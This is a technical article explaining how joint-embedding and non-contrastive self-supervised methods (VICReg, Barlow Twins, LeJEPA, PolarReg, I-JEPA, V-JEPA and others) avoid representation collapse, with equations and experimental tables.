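The number of directions with a ratio above 1 limits how many can grow out of the collapsed state. To test this, De Melo Costa and colleagues trained JEPAs with linear encoders on three tabular datasets. On each dataset, they ran every combination of nine predictor scales and ten masking levels with three random seeds. Of the 810 runs, 804 finished. The rank correlation between the predicted limit and the effective rank of the representations was 0.91 on both aloi and helena, and 0.62 on jannis. In jannis, several of the main directions have almost the same variance, which makes it harder to treat them separately.

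As expected, accuracy was lower with large-scale predictors when the encoder received most of the input. Average accuracy, normalised within each dataset, fell from 0.87 with small-scale predictors to 0.59 with large-scale ones.

They also simulated the linear model with the predictor training alongside the encoder. Predictions from the starting weights of whether the network would collapse were right in all 104 runs when both learned at the same rate, and in 102 of 104 when the predictor learned ten times faster. Treating the predictor as fixed is therefore a good approximation near collapse, at least in a linear network.

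The ratio is a poor predictor of collapse in transformers. In a transformer JEPA trained on jannis, four of the five settings whose median ratio started above 1 collapsed, while six settings that started below 1 learned. On CIFAR-10, image models learned even though their median ratio started at about 0.01. The theory requires only some directions to have a ratio above 1, so the median is a crude summary. Even so, these results make it an unreliable basis for approving or rejecting a transformer run.

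### ResidualPred

The theory suggests that large random predictor weights are dangerous at the start of training. ResidualPred, the modified transformer predictor that De Melo Costa and colleagues compared with a spread term, therefore starts close to the identity. Transformers split an input into pieces called tokens, and attention sets how much information each token takes from the others. A randomly initialised predictor averages over all tokens almost equally. ResidualPred adds a large bonus, initially 10, to the attention score between a token and itself, so each visible token at first attends almost entirely to itself. In image models, the tokens that stand for hidden parts don't get the bonus, because they need information from the visible ones.

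The table gives I-JEPA's linear evaluation accuracy in percent. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the ImageNet runs lasted only 30 epochs and used low resolution.

| Dataset | Standard predictor | ResidualPred |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.8 | 40.9 |
| STL-10 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 37.1 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet | 25.2 | 31.7 |

The gain on ImageNet shrank from 6.5 to about 3.5 points when training lasted 90 epochs, so part of the benefit is faster learning. ResidualPred doesn't reliably prevent collapse. In the hardest settings on jannis, two of its nine runs escaped collapse, compared with none of nine with the standard predictor.

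It is also unclear whether ResidualPred works for the reason the theory gives. On images, the ratio measured at the start of training didn't distinguish it from the standard predictor. In all nine comparisons, a difference in the drive appeared only after the predictor alone had been trained for a few steps. When the researchers froze ResidualPred at its starting weights on ImageNet-100, accuracy fell from 42.7 to 9.9 percent and effective rank from 82 to 1.7, so the predictor evidently has to keep adapting during training.

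### What linear theory leaves out

In these models, collapse means that the weights go to zero, because a linear network without offsets has no other way to give every input the same output. A real network can also produce a large constant output, and rescaling its output to length 1 makes the size of the weights much less important. The average output is always zero in Tian's model, but not in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that it matters in SimSiam, and DirectPred did worse when Tian and colleagues subtracted it before computing the predictor.

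The theory is also better at predicting whether a network leaves the collapsed state than what it learns afterwards. In the linear model with a fixed predictor, the fastest-growing direction eventually dominates. In all 17 settings that De Melo Costa and colleagues simulated, effective rank fell to between 1.00 and 1.04, even though the encoder had escaped total collapse. In real training the predictor adapts and, as in Wen and Li's account, nonlinear layers let one feature affect how quickly the network learns another. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't replace measuring effective rank and accuracy during the run.

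## Adding a term that keeps the outputs spread out

Stop-gradients, predictors and moving averages don't change the loss, so a constant output still minimises it. Another group of methods changes the loss so that a constant output gives a high value. Gradients can then flow through both views, and the network needs neither a predictor nor a second set of weights. The best-known early methods of this kind, W-MSE, Barlow Twins and VICReg, appeared in 2020 and 2021.

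### Whitening the outputs

W-MSE, by Aleksandr Ermolov and colleagues, whitens the outputs before comparing them. It subtracts the batch average and multiplies the result by a matrix that decorrelates the channels and sets their variances to 1. The loss is the squared distance between the whitened outputs of the two views.

In the one-number example, whitening divides each output by its standard deviation, w√(1 + s). The expected squared difference becomes 2s/(1 + s), or 0.4 for s = 0.25. It doesn't depend on w, so shrinking the weight doesn't reduce it. An exactly constant output can't be whitened, because its standard deviation is zero.

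Computing the whitening matrix requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is possible only if the batch contains more photographs than there are channels. If it contains only slightly more, the covariance estimate is noisy. W-MSE therefore suits short outputs. Later methods avoid the inversion by turning the same two requirements into penalties.

### Barlow Twins

Jure Zbontar and colleagues' Barlow Twins computes the correlation Cᵢⱼ, across the batch, between channel i of the first view and channel j of the second. The loss is

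L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum is smallest when each channel agrees between the two views. The second is smallest when different channels are uncorrelated, so that they don't repeat each other.

Rescaling a channel doesn't change its correlations. In the one-number example, C is 0.8 for any nonzero w, so the loss is 0.04 and shrinking the weight doesn't lower it.

The second sum penalizes duplicated channels. Take the yes-or-no network from the section on detection, in which all 2,048 channels switch together between two values, and suppose that its outputs for the two views always agree. The first sum is zero, but each of the 2,048 × 2,047 correlations in the second is 1, so the loss is about 21,000 at the usual λ of 0.005.

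### VICReg

VICReg, by Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun, has separate terms for agreement, spread and duplication. In the version that Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, uses, the loss for N photographs and d channels is

L = (1/(Nd)) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖² + μ[V(Z) + V(Z′)] + ν[K(Z) + K(Z′)]

Here zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the outputs for the two views of photograph i, Z and Z′ are the two batches of outputs, and μ and ν are weights that the researcher chooses.

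- The first term pulls the two views of a photograph together.
- V is the average over channels of max(0, 1 − √(variance + ε)). It penalises any channel whose standard deviation is below 1 and ignores the others. The small constant ε, usually 0.0001, keeps the gradient finite when the variance is zero.
- K is the average squared covariance between two different channels. It penalises duplication.

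V and K are computed separately for each view, so the two views can come from different networks or different kinds of data. With a ResNet-50 trained for 1,000 epochs on ImageNet, Barlow Twins and VICReg both reached 73.2 percent accuracy in linear evaluation, about one percentage point below BYOL.

If V and K are both zero, the outputs vary in all d directions, which rules out total and dimensional collapse on that batch. Both can be zero only if the batch has more inputs than there are channels. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) trained a robot-control model with similar penalties, using 256 channels and batches of 64 inputs. The outputs for 64 inputs can vary in at most 63 directions, so the two penalties could never both be zero.

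### When collapse is the cheaper solution

A penalty is not a prohibition, and a network can reach a lower total loss by paying it. A collapsed batch has a prediction loss of zero and no covariance, so it pays only for its missing variance. Lee's loss counts the variance term once, which makes the price

μ(1 − √ε) = 0.99μ

Suppose the best solution with fully spread outputs has a prediction loss of 2.0 and incurs no penalties. Collapse then has a lower total loss whenever 0.99μ is below 2.0, which holds for any weight μ below about 2.02. VICReg counts the variance term for both views, which halves the limit to about 1.01. As Lee points out, a positive weight is therefore not enough to rule out collapse.

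The network can also settle between these two extremes. If every channel of the spread-out solution has a standard deviation of exactly 1, multiplying all the outputs by a factor a below 1 lowers the prediction loss to 2a² and raises the penalty to about μ(1 − a). The sum is smallest near a = μ/4.

| Weight μ | Cost of collapse | Cost at full size | Cheapest size a | Cost at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
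| 3 | 2.97 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

When the spread term has a weight of 1, the collapsed solution has half the loss of the full-size solution, but a network with outputs a quarter of the size has an even lower loss. This shrinking is harmless because smaller outputs lose no information. As the weight falls, the constant ε eventually removes the advantage of shrinking over collapse, and below a weight of 0.04 the collapsed solution has a lower loss than any shrunken copy.

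This calculation finds the solution with the lowest loss, which training may not reach. It also assumes that the network only rescales its outputs, whereas a real network can drop some features and keep others.

### Standard deviation or variance

VICReg penalises a low standard deviation in each channel. A penalty on low variance would also be zero once the standard deviation reaches 1, but the two penalties push the outputs apart with different strength when the spread is small.

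Let σ be the standard deviation of a channel. The penalty on the standard deviation is about 1 − σ, which has a slope of −1, so it pushes the outputs apart about equally hard at any spread. The penalty on the variance is 1 − σ², which has a slope of −2σ, so its push weakens as the outputs shrink. At σ = 0.1, the first push has a strength of about 1 and the second 0.2. The pull from the prediction loss also weakens in proportion to σ, so the variance penalty doesn't become stronger relative to that pull as the outputs shrink.

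In the rescaling example, the loss with a variance penalty is 2a² + μ(1 − a²), or μ + (2 − μ)a². It is lowest at size 1 when the weight μ is above 2 and at size 0 when μ is below 2, with no harmless minimum at an intermediate size. The weight below which the outputs collapse is therefore 2 instead of 0.04, which is 50 times higher.

Bardes and colleagues argued from the gradients that a variance penalty would fail. Dizayee tested this in October 2026 by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with each penalty, three times at every weight. The table shows linear evaluation accuracy in percent, and a dash means there was no run.

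| Weight μ | Variance penalty | Standard-deviation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | – | 18.6 (collapsed) |
| 0.01 | – | 76.6 |
| 0.1 | 18.0 (collapsed) | 82.9 |
| 0.3 | 18.3 (collapsed) | 88.2 |
| 0.4 | 84.8 | – |
| 0.5 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 86.6 | 87.7 |

On CIFAR-10, it makes no difference at a weight of 1 whether the penalty uses the variance or the standard deviation. As the weight decreases, the variance penalty starts to fail somewhere between 0.4 and 0.35, while the standard-deviation penalty works until somewhere between 0.01 and 0.003. These thresholds differ by a factor of 35 to 130, which is consistent with the factor of 50 from the simple calculation. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

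The calculation also implies that a larger ε should raise the lower limit, because the standard-deviation penalty behaves like a variance penalty once the spread is below √ε. When Dizayee raised ε from 0.0001 to 0.01, using a single random seed, the limit rose about tenfold, to between 0.05 and 0.1.

VICReg's usual settings correspond to a μ of 0.5 in these units, which is close to the point where the variance penalty failed. However, Dizayee measured that point with a stronger covariance term than VICReg's default. The exact limits apply to one small encoder and will differ elsewhere.

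A run near the limit can also look collapsed for a long time. With the standard-deviation penalty at a weight of 0.01, runs that avoided collapse were indistinguishable from collapsing ones until about epoch 50. Raising the weight too far makes training diverge, as happened with both penalties at a weight of 100.

### Comparing photographs or comparing channels

Contrastive methods push the outputs for different photographs apart, while Barlow Twins and VICReg make different output channels uncorrelated. Quentin Garrido and colleagues proved in 2022 that these two goals are closely related.

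Put the outputs in a matrix Z with one row per photograph and one column per channel. ZZᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of photographs, and ZᵀZ that of every pair of channels. The squares of all the entries have the same sum in both matrices. Separating the diagonal entries gives

(sum of squares over pairs of different channels) + Σⱼ ‖column j‖⁴ = (sum of squares over pairs of different photographs) + Σᵢ ‖row i‖⁴

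A covariance method reduces the first term on the left, and a contrastive method reduces the first term on the right. If all the rows and columns have fixed lengths, the other two terms are constant, so reducing either of the first terms reduces the other by the same amount.

Two photographs can have identical outputs even when the inner product between the channels is zero, because the channels' lengths also matter. Suppose both photographs have the output (1, 0). The first channel's column is then (1, 1) and the second's is (0, 0), so their inner product is zero and the covariance term adds no penalty. The equation still balances, as 0 + 4 = 2 + 2, but the 4 comes entirely from the first column. VICReg's variance term penalises this unequal division.

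The equation is exact for losses that use squared inner products. The equivalence is only approximate for SimCLR, because its loss uses exponentials, which give more weight to the most similar pairs. Garrido and colleagues found that better tuning closed much of the accuracy gap between the two families. The remaining differences are partly practical, since one family compares N² pairs of photographs and the other d² pairs of channels.

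*Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Huang, 2026) also connects the families, by modelling the two views' outputs jointly with a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Contrastive learning is a limiting case of this model. The paper also shows a problem that can arise when fitting a Gaussian to the outputs. If the covariance matrix Σ is computed from the same batch, the average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z for centred outputs always equals the number of channels. The term that should pull matching views together is then constant and has no effect.

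### LeJEPA and the Gaussian target

Variances and covariances don't describe a distribution completely. Suppose channel 1 is a random number g from a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and channel 2 is either g or −g, depending on a coin toss. Both channels have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are both zero, even though all the outputs lie on two crossing lines.

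LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in November 2025, instead specifies the whole distribution of the outputs. Its target is an isotropic Gaussian, a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction.

A linear model fitted to the representations gives the simplest argument for equal variances. The error in each of its coefficients is inversely proportional to the variance in that direction. If two directions each have a variance of 1, the total error is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If the same total variance is split into 1.9 and 0.1, the total error is proportional to 0.53 + 10, or about 10.5. Equal variances are therefore the better choice when we don't know which direction a later task will need. A similar argument supports the Gaussian shape for nearest-neighbour and kernel methods.

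The argument for an isotropic Gaussian target assumes that we know nothing about the task. Bai, Gong and colleagues (2026) changed this assumption in *MM-LeJEPA* for models that learn from video and sound together. For example, a model can recognise a guitar from information that the picture and the sound share. If some tasks use shared information like this, the best target is a Gaussian whose video and audio parts are correlated, but the isotropic target penalises that correlation.

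Testing whether a cloud with hundreds of dimensions is Gaussian is difficult, so LeJEPA tests it one direction at a time. Its spread term, SIGReg, works as follows:

1. Draw random directions, typically about 1,000, and draw new ones at every training step.
2. Project every output in the batch onto each direction, which gives one number z per photograph.
3. For a range of values of t, average exp(itz) over the batch. For numbers that are symmetric around zero, this is the average of cos(tz).
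4. Compare the result with exp(−t²/2), its value for a standard Gaussian. Square the differences, add them up over t with more weight near zero, and multiply by the batch size.
5. Average over the directions.

If the projections match a standard Gaussian in every direction, the whole cloud must be an isotropic Gaussian. When all outputs have collapsed to zero, the average cosine is 1 for every t, compared with a target of 0.14 at t = 2. For the two crossing lines, half of the projections onto the diagonal direction are exactly zero, and the average cosine at t = 2 is 0.51 instead of 0.14, although the variance is 1 as it should be.

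LeJEPA adds SIGReg to a prediction loss that pulls every view of a photograph towards the average output for its large crops, with weights λ and 1 − λ. It uses no stop-gradient, moving-average target or predictor. On ImageNet-100, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 83.9 percent accuracy, compared with 83.6 percent when a predictor was added. Averaging the network's weights still improved a small vision transformer from 81.1 to 84.1 percent.

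A large vision transformer trained with LeJEPA reached 79 percent in linear evaluation on ImageNet. About 50 smaller networks of eight types also all trained successfully with LeJEPA on a 10-class subset, scoring between 91.5 and 95 percent. On a dataset of about 11,000 galaxy images, a ResNet-34 trained with LeJEPA on only those images reached 78.2 percent, while DINOv3, a general-purpose image model trained on far more data, reached 71.4 percent with a small vision transformer.

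LeJEPA's training loss also tracks accuracy, unlike the losses in the section on detection. Its rank correlation with accuracy was about 0.85 in magnitude, and 0.99 after dividing the loss by λ to the power 0.4. A network can't get a low loss by collapsing, because the loss includes the spread term.

The weight still matters with SIGReg, however. For Gaussian outputs, its expected value depends on σ², so its outward push fades as σ approaches zero, just as the variance penalty's does. Multiplying SIGReg by the batch size makes the push much stronger but doesn't stop it from fading. VISReg, a variant from 2026, keeps a separate standard-deviation term to control the scale.

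### The dispute over isotropy

A year after LeJEPA, Das and Chaudhari (2026) argued in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg doesn't achieve its target and that the target is wrong.

Researchers tested SIGReg by searching for batches of 256 outputs that used only some of the 64 available directions, with the lowest possible SIGReg value. All the batches restricted to 48 directions passed as isotropic Gaussians at the usual 5 percent significance level, as did 90 percent of those restricted to 32.

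This happens because chance variation hides the missing directions. If Gaussian outputs use only r of d directions, with their total variance unchanged, the variance along a random direction typically differs from 1 by

√(2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)))

If the outputs fill only r = 48 of d = 64 dimensions, with variance averaging 1 across all 64, the variance along a random direction typically differs from 1 by about 0.10. In a batch of 256 numbers from a standard Gaussian, the measured variance differs from 1 by about 0.09 through chance alone, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two cases. With 1,024 numbers, the chance difference falls to 0.04, and the test detects the missing directions. Testing more directions doesn't help, because neither difference depends on how many are tested.

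Passing the test on one specially constructed batch is easier than passing it on thousands of ordinary ones, and even a weak push can add up over a long run. But Das and Chaudhari also measured a network during training on Tiny-ImageNet, using the participation ratio, which estimates the number of directions in use much as effective rank does. For a 64-channel output trained with SIGReg, the ratio rose from 22.6 after 40 epochs to 40.0 after 200, so the weak push evidently also acted slowly.

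Their objection to the target concerns the lengths of the outputs. In an isotropic Gaussian, an output's length is independent of its direction. The prediction loss works against this. If all views of photograph i have outputs of length ρᵢ, and Dᵢ measures how much their directions disagree, the loss is proportional to

Σᵢ ρᵢ²Dᵢ

Suppose two photographs have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and one output must have length 2 and the other length 1. Giving the longer output to the first photograph produces a loss of 0.1 × 2² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.8. Giving it to the second produces a loss of 0.1 × 1² + 0.4 × 2² = 1.7. The loss is therefore lower when ambiguous photographs, such as those with a hidden or very small object, have short outputs. These photographs tend to lie between classes, so an output's length comes to depend on its direction.

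To find out whether this dependence is useful, Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties. One matches the distribution of lengths to that of an isotropic Gaussian, another does the same for the angles between photographs, and a third makes length and direction independent. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-100 for 100 epochs:

| Spread term | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9 |
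| Lengths, angles and independence | 80.0 |
| Lengths and angles only | 81.0 |
| PolarReg | 82.4 |

Enforcing the Gaussian target more strictly improved accuracy over SIGReg, and dropping the independence requirement raised it further. The second gain is the direct evidence against the isotropic target, but it is only one point on one dataset.

The disagreement is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Das and Chaudhari reject the independence of length and direction, but they keep the even spread that prevents collapse. If the lengths and angles match their targets, the variances are nearly equal in all directions. For 256 channels, they prove that every eigenvalue of the matrix of average products between channels lies within 0.125 of 1.

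PolarReg is the final version of the lengths-and-angles penalty. At each step, it calculates where every output should move to match the two distributions, treats that position as a constant, and pulls the output towards it. This brings back a stop-gradient, although the target now comes from a known distribution as well as the network's outputs. Although the angle penalty compares pairs of photographs, like a contrastive method, it detects unused directions, as one would expect from the equation linking the two families.

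On ImageNet, a ViT-L vision transformer trained with PolarReg reached 77.2 percent accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 75.6 for LeJEPA. After 400 epochs, it reached 78.8 percent, compared with 77.0 for VISReg. But spread terms still don't give the best accuracy. With the smaller ViT-B and 400 epochs, PolarReg reached 76.7 percent, while DINO and iBOT, which use moving-average targets, reached 78.2 and 79.8.

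Das and Chaudhari also object that LeJEPA's accuracy depends heavily on λ, varying by up to 7.7 points on ImageNet-100. Balestriero and LeCun had described the same results as stable. The table shows some of these results for a ResNet-50, in percent. A dash means no result is available.

| λ | 2 views | 4 views | 8 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 81.4 | 79.9 | 76.7 |
| 0.01 | 83.5 | 84.4 | 83.6 |
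| 0.05 | – | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| 0.2 | – | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 77.7 |

With eight views, accuracy changes by less than a point between λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, but by 7.7 points over the full 500-fold range. None of these runs collapsed. The best λ rises with the number of views, so a value that works in one experiment may lower accuracy by several points in another. PolarReg used the same two step sizes in all of its experiments, which is a practical advantage if others can reproduce it.

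### A guarantee without a critical weight

In VICReg and LeJEPA, the prediction loss conflicts with the spread term, so the outcome depends on how the two are weighted. Sansone and colleagues, who distinguished the four kinds of collapse, designed a loss whose two parts can both be minimized at the same time.

One method fixes a large set of codes in advance, each a random list of +1s and −1s, and never trains them. The network compares its rescaled output with every code and turns the similarities into probabilities. One part of the loss is small when both views of a photograph get the same code with near certainty. The other part is small when the network uses all the codes equally often over the whole batch.

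A constant output always makes one of the two parts of the loss large. If the network gives every photograph the same code, the other codes go unused and the second part becomes very large. If it divides its probability evenly among 1,000 codes, the second part is at its minimum, but the first is log 1,000, or about 6.9, instead of nearly zero. A network that sorts the photographs evenly and consistently among the codes minimises both parts, so collapse can't be the best solution, whatever positive weights the two parts are given.

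Sansone and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, minimising this loss avoids all four kinds of collapse. The codes have to be at least nearly perpendicular, which random codes are when they are long. Each output then lines up with one code, and because the codes are used equally often, the outputs spread over all the available directions. There also have to be many more codes than categories. Otherwise, large groups of different photographs would share a code, which leads to intracluster collapse.

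The network must also be flexible enough to sort the photographs this way, and training must get close to the minimum. The proof describes the minimum but doesn't show that training will reach it, so a run that stops early or gets stuck has no guarantee. The experiments support the design on small image datasets and ImageNet-100, but its behaviour at larger scales is uncertain.

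## Choosing what a joint-embedding predictive architecture predicts, and checking which features survive

The safeguards described so far keep a network's outputs varied but don't determine what those outputs describe. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, that depends largely on which part of the input the researcher hides and which outputs the network has to predict.

I-JEPA, the version for images, hides rectangular blocks of a photograph. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, use this procedure:

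1. Cut the photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A photograph 224 pixels wide and high has 196 of them.
2. Choose four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20 percent of the photograph. Choose a context block that covers at least 85 percent, and remove every patch that overlaps a target.
3. Pass the remaining context patches through the online encoder, which outputs one representation per patch.
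4. Give these representations to the predictor, along with a mask token for each hidden patch. The mask token encodes where the patch is but not what it contains.
5. Pass the photograph through the target encoder and keep the outputs for the hidden patches.
6. Compute the squared distance between predictions and targets. Update the online encoder and the predictor by gradient descent, then move the target weights towards the online weights.

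I-JEPA therefore has the same safeguards as BYOL: a stop-gradient, a predictor and a moving-average target, whose decay rate rises from 0.996 to 1.

The squared distance causes a problem when several things could fill the hidden block. If the context shows a pavement and a parked car, the block might contain a fire hydrant or a pedestrian. The best single guess is the average of their representations, which may describe neither. Giakoumoglou and colleagues give the predictor an extra random input so that it can produce different guesses. During training, one small network infers this input from both the context and the target, and another learns to predict it from the context alone. A penalty keeps their outputs close, so the extra input can't simply encode the target. The penalty doesn't restrict the encoder's outputs, so the model still needs the moving-average target to avoid collapse.

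### From hidden patches to future frames

V-JEPA applies the same idea to video, but its loss uses absolute instead of squared differences. Meta trained *V-JEPA 2* (2025) on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could predict the effects of actions. It keeps the stop-gradient and the moving average. It reached 77.3 percent accuracy on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising actions in short videos.

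That is far from collapse, but each patch's representation contained little about what was at that location. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the loss. The predictor outputs a representation for every patch, hidden or visible, but V-JEPA 2 applies the loss only to the hidden ones. The encoder can therefore use the visible patches' representations to store information about the whole scene. The researchers added a loss on the visible patches, then applied both losses at several encoder layers. Segmentation, which assigns a category to each pixel, tests how much local information the representations contain. Its score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100.

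| Loss | Segmentation | Action recognition (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden patches only | 22.2 | 72.8 | 82.2 |
| Hidden and visible patches | 33.8 | 62.5 | 72.6 |
| Both, at several layers | 38.6 | 72.1 | 80.8 |

The second row shows a trade-off between local detail and recognition, and the third row shows that most of the lost recognition can be recovered. The weight on the new loss also matters, because the network can lower that loss by copying visible patches. Raising a constant weight from 0.2 to 1 reduced the segmentation score from 29.6 to 24.6, and action recognition fell to 51.1 percent. The scores in the table come from a version that weights visible patches by their distance from the hidden ones. The finished V-JEPA 2.1, which is also larger and trained on more images, reaches 47.9 in segmentation and 77.7 percent in action recognition.

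Other recent models don't use a moving average. Apple's *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) found that a frozen target network is enough for video. DINO-WM, a model for controlling robots, freezes its encoder and trains only the predictor. Freezing the encoder rules out collapse, but it limits the representation to what the encoder learned beforehand.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the encoder and predictor together. The encoder turns each video frame into 192 numbers, and the predictor predicts the next frame's numbers from the current ones and the robot's action. The loss is the squared prediction error plus 0.1 times SIGReg, the Gaussian spread term. Gradients flow through both the prediction and the target. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours.

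To plan, LeWorldModel encodes the current frame and a picture of the goal. It predicts where many action sequences would lead and searches for the one whose final representation is closest to the goal's. The robot carries out the first few actions, then the model plans again. Planning takes less than a second, 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, mainly because each frame is represented by one short list of numbers instead of about 200 patch representations. On Push-T, where an agent pushes a block into position, the success rate was 18 percent higher than that of PLDM, an earlier model with seven loss terms. LeWorldModel did worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM on the simplest task, moving between two rooms.

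*UniJEPA* (Lanji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar Gaussian term in a model that predicts both colour changes in images and the next frame of a video. Without the term, the representations varied in only three directions.

| Model | What it predicts | Safeguard | Key figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | Hidden blocks of a photograph | Stop-gradient, predictor, moving average | Decay rate rises from 0.996 to 1 |
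| V-JEPA 2 | Hidden patches of a video | Stop-gradient, predictor, moving average | 77.3% in action recognition |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Hidden and visible patches, at several layers | Stop-gradient, predictor, moving average | 47.9 in segmentation |
| DINO-WM | Next frame, given an action | Frozen encoder | About 200 times as many representations per frame as LeWorldModel |
| LeWorldModel | Next frame, given an action | SIGReg | 48 times faster planning than DINO-WM |
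| UniJEPA | Colour changes and next frame | Gaussian spread term | 3 directions left without the term |

### A background that satisfies the loss

A spread term makes the representation vary, but any source of variation can satisfy it. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) demonstrated this with 17-frame videos of a single moving dot. The model received the dot's movement between frames as the action. The background was either random noise or a photograph. In some videos it changed every frame, and in others it stayed the same throughout but differed from one video to the next.

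Suppose the background is fixed noise, and the encoder simply copies some of its pixel values. VICReg's loss then works out as follows:

- The prediction loss is zero if the predictor repeats its input, because the next frame has the same background.
- The variance penalty is zero if the noise is strong enough, because each video has a different background.
- The covariance penalty is zero because the noise pixels are independent of each other.

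The total loss is zero, yet the representation contains nothing about the dot. The predictor could also predict the dot once it had learned to use the action, but encoding the dot can't improve a loss that is already zero. The representation's effective rank would be at its maximum. Balestriero and LeCun complain in *LeJEPA* (2025) that a network can satisfy many earlier safeguards with degenerate outputs. Copied Gaussian noise would also satisfy their own SIGReg if its variance is 1.

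Sobal and colleagues trained models on a million videos and fitted a linear layer to read the dot's position. The JEPAs located the dot well when the background changed but failed when it was fixed, whether they used VICReg or SimCLR's contrastive loss, and even after separate tuning for each noise level. A model that reconstructed pixels still found the dot at noise levels up to 1.5 times the dot's brightness. The JEPAs also did worse when the researchers added a second, motionless dot instead of noise.

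One alternative that did well in all of these settings trained the encoder so that a linear layer could work out the action from two consecutive representations. But this method keeps only what the actions affect, so in a test with three dots, it missed useful information about the dots that the actions didn't affect. Feeding the network the differences between frames would remove a fixed background, along with anything useful in it. Sobal and colleagues suggest penalising representations that stay constant over time, which a spread term computed across different videos doesn't do.

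Their experiment is a toy one, and they only conjecture that the same thing happens in realistic video. They give the example of a model trained on dashcam video, which might learn to represent the slow, predictable clouds instead of the traffic.

### Which features a JEPA favours

In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) calculated this preference for a linear encoder with L layers. For each feature, let λ be the covariance between its value in the context and its value in the target, and let ρ be λ divided by the variance of the context value. ρ is the regression coefficient, the number by which the best linear prediction of the target value multiplies the context value. In the one-number example, ρ is 1/(1 + s), so noisier features have a lower ρ.

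With a stop-gradient and suitably aligned small starting weights, the encoder's weight w for a feature changes at rate

JEPA: λw^(3 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³

Reconstruction: λw^(2 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³

Setting each rate to zero gives a final weight of ρ^L for the JEPA and ρ^(L/(L+1)) for reconstruction. The table compares a clean feature with a noisy one.

| Method | Layers | Weight for ρ = 0.9 | Weight for ρ = 0.5 |
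|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| JEPA | 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Reconstruction | 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Reconstruction | 5 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

With five layers, the JEPA gives the clean feature about 19 times the weight of the noisy one, compared with 1.6 times for reconstruction.

Encoder depth also affects the order of learning. For two features with the same λ and these values of ρ, starting from a weight of 0.001, the JEPA takes roughly 5 percent longer to learn the noisy feature than the other if the encoder has two layers, and roughly 60 percent longer if it has five. Reconstruction learns both at nearly the same time. In one simulation where the features with the highest λ had the lowest ρ, reconstruction learned those features first and the JEPA learned them last.

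This bias is useful when noisy features are irrelevant, which is consistent with the success of Sobal's JEPAs when backgrounds change. But a fixed background has a ρ of exactly 1, so the bias favours it too. In the drive-decay theory of De Melo Costa and colleagues, predictable directions also grow first.

Littwin and colleagues assume that features are independent, so each can only help to predict itself. Levy (2026) drops this assumption in *Predictive Closure*. For example, a traffic light's next colour may be hard to predict, but its current colour helps to predict whether the cars will stop. Encoding the light adds an error for the light itself but reduces the error for the cars, so a JEPA can still keep the light in its representation. In Levy's controlled experiments, unpredictable features became better represented when they helped to predict others. A feature's own predictability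 is therefore not enough to determine whether it will survive.

### Patch features that degrade in long training

A feature can also be present early in training and fade later. Like many JEPAs, DINOv3 learns from a moving-average target, though it isn't a JEPA in the narrow sense. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's ImageNet accuracy kept improving during long training while its results on tasks that need local detail got worse, so tracking ImageNet accuracy alone would have missed the decline. At 200,000 steps, a patch's representation resembled those of related patches nearby. By 600,000 steps, it also resembled those of many irrelevant patches, and the patches' outputs had grown more similar to the output that summarises the whole image.

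The remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier checkpoint of the network as a reference. It rescales each patch's output to length 1 and makes these outputs the rows of a matrix X, so the Gram matrix XXᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. The added loss is the squared difference between the current network's Gram matrix and the checkpoint's.

Suppose two saddle patches in the bicycle photograph had a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to a patch of wall. If their similarity to the wall has since risen to 0.6, each of the two saddle-wall pairs contributes (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the total penalty is 1.

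*HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, trained with the Gram loss at a weight of 0.1 for another 20,000 steps after its main training run. The reference was a frozen checkpoint from step 200,000, before the patch features had degraded. This checkpoint received sharper images without colour distortions, which gave the encoder cleaner similarities to copy.

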